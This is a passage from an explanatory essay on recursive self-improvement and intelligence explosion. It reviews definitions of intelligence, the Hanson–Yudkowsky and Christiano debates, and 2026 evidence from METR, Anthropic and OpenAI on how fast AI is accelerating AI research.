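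Bits also add up across unrelated tasks. If the planner achieves 10 bits in each of a hundred rounds, the total is 1,000 bits, though it plans no better than it did in the first. In a comment on the post, Hanson asked what distinguished this measure from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is "efficient" optimisation, which he measured by dividing optimisation by the resources used. A hundred rounds that use a hundred times as much computing therefore count for no more than one round. Dividing works well when the resource is computing time, but it is much less clear how to compare a system that uses more electricity with one that needed more training. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems and offered the measure as an ideal.

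The remaining term in Yudkowsky's definition is "cross-domain". Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a strong optimiser, but only at chess. Natural selection works across domains, since it produced the bee and the beaver, but only through trials on enormous numbers of real animals. The definition therefore ranks both Deep Blue and natural selection below a human engineer. Nothing can optimise well in *every* possible world, so even a very general intelligence is general only over some range of problems.

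### Legg and Hutter's average

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put breadth at the centre of their definition. In their view, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) report, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings. They also gave a formula:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

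In a simple example with only three environments, the descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An all-rounder scores 0.4 in each environment, for a weighted total of 0.35. A specialist scores 0.9 at Go and 0.1 at the other two. If Go has the longest description, the specialist's total is 0.19 and the all-rounder wins. But the length of a description depends on the language used. In a programming language with a built-in command for Go, Go might have the shortest description, and the specialist would win with 0.49.

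Hibbard (2008) showed that Legg and Hutter's formula is unbiased only with a restriction on the abstract computer that runs the descriptions, which serves as the programming language here. So their measure still has the problem of choosing what to count. It also ignores how much computing the agent uses, but Kurzweil's definition, which appears alongside theirs in Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), includes limited resources and time.

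Neither Yudkowsky's measure nor Legg and Hutter's shows whether an AI could start a feedback loop. An AI with a very high average might lack a skill that AI research requires, and one with a poor average might still be excellent at AI research.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, is a good test of what self-improvement does in a single domain. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it used no data from human games and played itself millions of times. Within days it could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players. Like its successor AlphaZero, it learned from its own games, so each improvement in its play produced better games to learn from.

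AlphaGo Zero's self-play did not lead to an intelligence explosion because the program could only produce Go moves. People had written the learning rule, chosen the size of the network and designed the search, and skill at Go doesn't help with any of those tasks. Self-play could at most bring the program closer to perfect play.

Yudkowsky still counted the result in his favour. Go programs had been no threat to professionals, and about two years later they were far better than them, without having redesigned themselves. AlphaGo Zero had also become stronger by learning without centuries of accumulated human knowledge about the game. Yudkowsky had understood Hanson to say that such knowledge would protect people from being overtaken quickly.

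This is strong evidence that the best human players are far from the limit of what is possible, and that AI can pass them quickly. It is weaker evidence about fields where a program can't perfectly simulate the consequences of its actions. Go also had little commercial value, so fewer people had looked for a better method than would in a large industry, which left more room for a sudden jump.

If AlphaGo Zero had learned AI research as well as it learned Go, it could have improved the parts of itself that its makers had kept fixed, so ability in that one domain would have been enough. But AI research is much less uniform than Go, which is the first reason breadth might matter.

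### What breadth could contribute

AI research involves choosing a question, reading what others have tried, writing code, working out why a run failed, and deciding whether the result means anything. Suppose writing code takes 60% of the time on a project. An AI that did only the coding, and did it instantly, would make the project 2.5 times as fast. If the AI could do 95% of the work instantly, the project would be 20 times as fast. The last few skills therefore matter a great deal, but they are all skills that AI research uses, so the AI doesn't need unrelated ones such as plumbing.

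Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which researchers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that does many tasks very well but can't handle AI theory or changes to itself. Its ability across many domains wouldn't be enough to start recursive self-improvement, but the researchers might still improve it fairly smoothly all the way to average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this scenario less likely than a runaway but could find nothing to rule it out.

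Breadth could also let one improvement help in many fields. A better way of remembering would have made AlphaGo Zero better at Go, but in a general system it could help with chip design, chemistry and the search for the next improvement. This can happen in two ways, which people often confuse. DeepMind used one learning method for all three of AlphaZero's games but trained a separate network for each. A better method therefore helped in every game, but skill at chess didn't transfer to shogi. In a system with one network for everything, the skills themselves can transfer. "Hyperagents" reports a small example of this, in which practices that self-editing agents had developed on paper review and robotics helped them produce a grader for mathematics.

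Bensinger cites human science as evidence that skills carry over very widely. Our ancestors' brains did not evolve separate parts for astrophysics, economics and topology, yet people developed all of these fields within a few centuries of one another. He would be extremely surprised by an AI method that reached human level in astrophysics but couldn't do so in biochemistry. This seems right about reasoning, but biochemistry also requires its own experiments, which might take months because cells need time to grow, even if an AI learned to reason like a biochemist very quickly.

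Lastly, breadth lets a system use better thinking to affect the world. If Kasparov had been free to beat Deep Blue by any means, he could have kicked it off the table. That would have taken far less thought than winning at chess, and Deep Blue couldn't have predicted or stopped it. An AI trying to get more chips might have to negotiate a contract, raise money or persuade an official, and skill at coding would help little with those tasks. This matters most to people who worry about who holds power. Breadth also brings in money, because the work of a system that can do many jobs can be sold in many markets.

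### Hanson on "betterness"

All of this assumes there is something general to improve. Hanson mocked that assumption in *The Betterness Explosion*, a blog post from June 2011. He imagined somebody discovering a theory of "betterness" and using it to become healthier, richer and better organised. This person would then use the theory to improve the theory, and so on until he had left everyone else behind.

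Hanson thought "intelligence" was a word for being good at many mental tasks, much as "betterness" covers both a better cup of tea and a better car. Nobody worries about a betterness explosion, because such improvements have almost nothing in common. A theory of intelligence might exist, but he doubted it would add much power.

The comparison is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single substance that an AI could have more of. But even if intelligence is a vague concept, the abilities it covers could share some causes. Physical fitness is vague too, and a stronger heart helps with running, swimming and carrying furniture. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) similarly argues that an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". The "bitter lesson" is the observation that general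 learning methods with more computing power have tended to beat programs built on hand-written expertise. Whether intelligence is more like fitness or betterness is therefore a factual question about how many separate parts it has.

### How many pieces ability has

Hanson's answer is that there are a lot of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen of his arguments against a small team's AI suddenly overtaking the world. Several are about generality:

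- People are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to our ancestors.
- Many distinct modules in the brain seem to contribute to each task.
- High-level design has made only a modest difference to how well AI systems perform.
- Intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of some powerful common factor. Hanson accepted the pattern but replied that it would also appear if each task used many of the same modules. Improving one module would then help with every task, but only slightly. If every task used a hundred modules for equal amounts of time, making one of them infinitely fast would speed up each task by about 1%.

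Yudkowsky thought the brain looked more like a few major systems working together than many small ones. If so, improving one system could help a great deal with everything. He also pointed out that there aren't twenty species that each excel at a different part of intelligence. Hanson instead attributed our lead over chimpanzees to culture. Sharing knowledge brings little benefit until a species can do it well enough, and then a great deal, so a small difference in brains could have had enormous effects.

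Neither of them could settle this by looking at brains. Muehlhauser also agreed with a reader that Hanson's list sounds much more certain than the works Hanson cites.

Language models have since provided better evidence, which supports each of them on a different point. Developers train a single network, mostly to predict text, and larger versions have improved at translation, programming and law together. That is hard to explain if people have to build each ability separately. But Hanson also predicted in 2011 that the breadth of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with general design as a minor addition. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing on some of the largest computers ever built, which is much closer to his prediction than to a clever program built with few resources.

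### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler accepts that AI could improve AI rapidly but denies that this requires a general agent. He notes that AI development is already a collection of tasks. One service could propose network designs, another prepare data, another write faster code for the chips, and another test the results. Each would do a limited job and stop. If somebody needed a new ability, a service that develops other services would provide it. Drexler calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services".

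No single system in this picture could rewrite itself. The ability across many domains belongs to the collection as a whole, much as a modern economy can build an airliner though no single person knows how. If the collection took AI far beyond human level within a few years, this would still be an intelligence explosion under the outcome definition.

Specialised services would have advantages, since a narrow system is easier to test and can't easily do anything outside its job, but they would have to communicate. A service that prepared data without knowing what the network designer was attempting would often prepare the wrong data, and an AI that understood both jobs would notice the mistake. Companies have so far found it more practical to train one general model and give it different instructions for different jobs. AlphaEvolve, which resembles one of Drexler's services when it speeds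 up a kernel, uses a general Gemini model to write its proposals.

Drexler therefore makes a good case that improvement doesn't need a single agent with its own goals. His case that it doesn't need a single system with broad knowledge is weaker, at least judging by how AI has developed since 2019.

### Why AI research would come first

Even a system that could learn anything might not learn AI research early. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this in a 2022 comment on Soares and Bensinger's account of recursive self-improvement. He wrote that improving AI is one of the activities people engage in, and asked why AI would be so much better at it than at the others. If AI reached human level at most things at around the same time, it would reach human level at AI research then too.

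He expected AI to gain different abilities at different times. He guessed, using numbers he called made up, that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Within AI research, AI would take over some parts while people still added value in others, so progress would speed up over years. By the time AI could do the research by itself, it would already be doing "crazy stuff" elsewhere in the economy.

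Christiano contrasted this with his reading of Yudkowsky, in which an early AI stalls until a single innovation pushes *k*, the ratio from the compiler example, above 1. The AI then takes off in a world that still looks much like ours. Christiano argued that even very weak systems can have a *k* above 1, so the important question is how long each improvement takes.

He also questioned one reason for expecting AI to be unusually good at improving itself. People have a large brain area for vision but nothing comparable for reading code, so Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI with a "codic cortex" might find programming as easy as we find seeing. But the models that learned to program did so from human code, in human styles and with human tools.

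Christiano expected that when AI doubled the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median guess of about $1 trillion. If the latest reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $135 billion, and the value to users is probably higher. So a doubling now would roughly fit the lower end of his prediction, though a doubling in 2022 would have contradicted it.

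The replies mostly defended sudden change without defending self-improvement as its cause. Soares expected AI to cross a threshold like the one humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. He granted that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused such thresholds with the one for self-improvement. Bensinger added that science often advances when many things suddenly fit together, and that an AI able to do real science might make advances possible in many fields at once.

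Another participant thought that Christiano had underestimated how much breadth would help AI research. They argued that an AI that understood neural networks well enough to contribute would understand neuroscience, chip design and mathematics about as well. By combining these fields, it might find changes that cut the computing needed a hundredfold, whereas Christiano expected twofold or perhaps tenfold. Christiano answered that people would make such changes gradually anyway, and that AI would make them slightly faster before it made them radically faster.

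Christiano's question is still a good one. AI companies choose what to train and have strong reasons to train AI for their own work first, so AI could become good at AI research much earlier than it otherwise would, even without a codic cortex. This answers the question better than saying that thresholds exist.

### Whether coding and mathematics would be enough

The leading systems of 2026 are far better at coding and mathematics than at many tasks that people find easier. This is because training works best where good answers can be distinguished from bad ones, and a computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof. Scientific American noted that AI had found new algorithms and excelled at formal mathematics, while people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. Early tests of AI agents on open-ended research also found them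 much better at engineering than at reaching conclusions that experts would accept.

A system like this can speed up research a lot, but it is limited by whatever people still have to do. In the example where coding takes 60% of the time, research would become only 2.5 times as fast even if coding took no time at all. The real limit may be higher, because people work differently when code takes little effort to produce. A researcher who can test only ten ideas has to choose them well, but her judgement matters less if an AI can write and run code for a thousand. AlphaEvolve works this way. This approach helps only when small experiments give reliable answers and there is enough computing power to run a thousand of them.

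An AI that is a superb programmer might also fix its own weaknesses by writing exercises for the skills it lacks. This should work for any skill that a program can grade. Judgement about which lines of research are worth pursuing is much harder to improve this way, because it may take a year and an expensive training run to find out whether a choice was right. A company that trains a few large models a year gets very few such results to learn from.

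On the other hand, a specialist can build something broader than itself. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though its programmers couldn't have, and an AI that knew nothing about medicine could still design a learning method that worked well on medical data. People would have to supply the data and perhaps judge the results, but the system that started the loop would not need skill in medicine, law or negotiation. Weakness in those fields would limit what it could do in the world until it or its owners built a successor without the same gaps. Weakness at choosing and interpreting experiments is more serious, because building the successor depends on those skills.

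## How strong the feedback is in 2026

A model that writes good code helps produce a better model only if the code saves engineers time, the saved time leads to more or better experiments, and those experiments produce methods that make the next model more capable. The effect can shrink at every step. AI companies have published a lot about the code and much less about the later steps. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

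### Code and engineering time

Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated. Engineers still direct and review the work.

The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of how much faster engineers work. If engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they used to spend writing their own, Claude could write all of it without saving them any time. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is for work that would not otherwise have happened.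 In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody was going to spend that long on the fixes, so Claude did not free up four years for research by making them.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research found that developers judge their own speed badly.

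METR ran that research as a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown in that trial is a poor guide to 2026, because the tools are now badly out of date and the developers were working on code they already knew well, where AI helps less. But the error in their estimates is still informative. They thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold.

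METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. These numbers are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. This reluctance is making trials that can forbid AI hard to run with the people they would be most useful to study. In METR's later survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

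### Experiments and research judgement

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to speed it up by a factor of 4.

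This result is strong evidence that Claude has become better than people at a particular kind of optimisation. But Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already heavily optimised the code for leading models. The test also supplies the goal and the score, which are often the hardest things to get right in research.

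In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents more freedom and asked them to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents proposed and ran all the experiments themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

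Anthropic has also tried to measure how well Claude judges what to do next in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% when it came from Mythos Preview. Choosing moments where the researcher had gone wrong favoured Claude. On 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests progress between models, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

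Anthropic published its broadest measure in September 2026. Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Chan and colleagues explain that this means AI completes the work autonomously with only high-level human supervision, and that the share was 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. More importantly, the figure doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up progress. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work, and the rest includes the decisions about what to train, progress might be only slightly faster than before.

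OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month in *Research acceleration*, which said the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The measurements were again the company's own, and a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam saw a flat line rather than an acceleration in OpenAI's data on real research tasks.

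The two readings can both be right, because a model can become much more useful to researchers while still failing the same hard tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Finding out why a large training run went wrong is a common part of building a model, so a model's failures at this task could delay a lot of other work.

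Outside researchers have directly tested AI agents on open-ended research, though only on a very small scale. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The answers weren't public, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and stronger models have since appeared. Still, a study's own researchers are much better placed than an automatic grader to notice when a well-executed experiment doesn't support its conclusion.

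Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, according to the company, agents' total working hours passed humans' in March 2026. By August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, agents actively worked only about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked. Setting up and supervising AI also rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

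### The pace of improvement

The best evidence on the last steps of the chain is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

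The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included several models Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

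The statistical interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The index's focus on well-specified tasks also matters, because AI already does best on these tasks and they depend least on research judgement.

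METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this a guess. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. This is reasonably consistent with Anthropic's finding in September 2026 that there had been no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's result is therefore less of a reversal than the headlines suggested, though it covers newer models and comes from people outside the company.

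One explanation that METR confidently rules out is faster growth in the computing power used for training. This makes the result more striking than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency has tripled. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then have supplied about 42% of past growth in capability and computing power 58%. If the second part grew no faster than before, everything else, including algorithms and data, had to improve about three times as fast to bring the total to 1.9:

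(1.9 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 3.1

That is rough, because the two growth rates describe the whole industry and not just Anthropic. But it suggests that research changed more than benchmark scores did.

It is still much smaller than the productivity gain Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Some of the difference must be exaggeration, and some probably reflects limits on research that faster engineers can't remove, such as computing power for experiments. If labour is a third of research effort, as the salary data discussed under bottlenecks suggest, 12 times as much labour increases effort only 2.3-fold (12^(1/3)).

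Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's complaint that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and the redactions left its main conclusions intact. Those conclusions deserve more weight than a company's own announcement, but much less than a published dataset.

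METR had also disagreed with Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI research might speed up before AI could do all of it. In November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

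### Whether the loop sustains itself

A faster pace is not the same as a pace that keeps rising by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and training compute. In their September 2026 model, this depends on multiplying three quantities:

1. The return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year.
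2. The proportional increase in research effort that one more ECI point brings. Call this *e*. Hardly anyone has measured it.
3. The number of ECI points that come from greater efficiency. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time the computing power behind them grew by a factor of 2.72, and the calculation assumes that better algorithms count the same as more computing power.

The loop sustains itself if

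1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1,

so *e* has to exceed about 0.15. In other words, a model one ECI point better than the last must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the question is whether switching from one to the other made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of that period and a fourfold speed-up, the figure from Anthropic's poll, at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

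Suppose a better algorithm raises efficiency by 10%. The next model then gains about 0.6 ECI points, and research effort rises by a little under 6%. But with a return of 1, effort has to rise by 10% for efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate. The loop supplies slightly more than half of that increase, and the company has to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips. If it stopped doing so, progress would slow.

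Like the compiler with a *k* below 1, a loop like this can still speed up progress a great deal. If the loop returns 56% of each gain and outside inputs keep growing as before, algorithmic progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the pace those inputs would produce alone. Growth in training compute would raise that pace further. So METR's finding that progress has doubled does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, since a weaker loop could produce the same doubling.

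The verdict also depends on some very uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of algorithmic progress that puts it at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to research to 2.1 if effort still tripled. On the other hand, they point out that an engineer's speed-up is larger than the resulting increase in research effort, because labour is only part of that effort. Combining these possibilities changes the answer:

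| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Labour's share of research effort | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain from the fourfold poll result | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | All of it | 15% | 9% | No |
| 10-fold | All of it | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| 3-fold | One third | 15% | 3% | No |
| 10-fold | One third | 7% | 3% | No |

The second row probably overstates AI's contribution, because it ignores computing power for experiments and assumes the poll is accurate. The last two rows use more realistic assumptions about what an engineer's time contributes. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from the data up to mid-2026 that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but that conclusion could be wrong.

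Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over two years could hide a recent rise. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it must have started at 1% or less. Companies have only just begun to use AI labour on a large scale, so research from before 2026 can't show the effects.

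The newer polls allow a very rough check on the latest step. Going from a sixfold to a twelvefold productivity gain would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model were no more than about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. The growth rates in the model imply about 17 points a year before the acceleration, or 32 at 1.9 times that pace, so 4.5 points would take less than two months. If the two models were three months apart at that pace, the gain would be about 9% per point, the same as the earlier average. So the doubling in reported productivity isn't clear evidence that each point of capability now helps research more than it used to.

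Better data could make estimates of the feedback's strength much more precise. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for research compared with salaries and experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking capital's share of research spending, among other measures, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), because benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated. If AI were replacing researchers, money should move from wages to computing. The most direct test would be to keep a research team's people and chips fixed, give it successively better models, and measure whether its progress kept accelerating.

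### What could strengthen the loop or stall it

Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but they expect newer systems to be approaching it. The group includes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Their main reason is how much the research workforce could grow. If AI matched expert researchers at about the cost of running today's systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. After full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research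 projects by mid-2028.

Full automation matters in this argument because a larger AI workforce would otherwise spend most of its time waiting for people, as Anthropic's agents already do. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. But they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow research.

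Anthropic argues that good judgement may not be essential. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, it says, and most progress consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If people only had to set the direction, each person could direct far more work. This is plausible for routine improvements, which have accounted for most past gains in algorithms. But the gains wouldn't necessarily compound, because a company might use up the routine improvements sooner and then need the rarer ideas.

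Cunningham and colleagues describe how that could produce a "growth spurt". AI might improve some stages of training until the other stages limit any further gain, as happened with AlphaEvolve's kernel. Some code also has little room left to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The parts of training that AI can improve most easily are probably those where it can check results with little time or compute. The 52-fold speed-up came from this kind of work. An early acceleration could therefore come from these parts and stop when they have no gains left, unless AI also got better at designing new kinds of network.

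Data is another possible limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers can partly make up for the shortage by training models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. This works better for AI research, where an agent can test a change and see whether training improves, than for biology. The loop could therefore strengthen for AI research while progress in other fields remained much slower.

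METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no convincing evidence that algorithmic progress, data, or computing power for training or experiments would become a serious bottleneck within twelve months. This is the most important evidence against expecting the loop to stall soon, because METR could see internal data that the economists couldn't. But METR says its view changed during the assessment and that it may have missed something, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Twelve months is also a short period for this question, because diminishing returns could take several years to become visible.

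According to METR's report, AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there. If AI begins to make such contributions, the part of the chain that now depends most on people would start to speed up too, and measurements of how AI helps human engineers would no longer be a good way to estimate the strength of the loop.

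Forecasters did not expect this much so soon. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) gave 8%. A doubling at one company falls short of that, and the estimate that includes other developers' models is only 1.4 times. But the doubling came about three years before the deadline, so a forecaster who gave 8% now has good reason to raise it.

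Some of the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A loop that still needs outside inputs to keep up its pace is more vulnerable to such delays than a self-sustaining one would be. Developers could still choose to slow down a self-sustaining loop, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to do in September while METR's staff were still working at his company.
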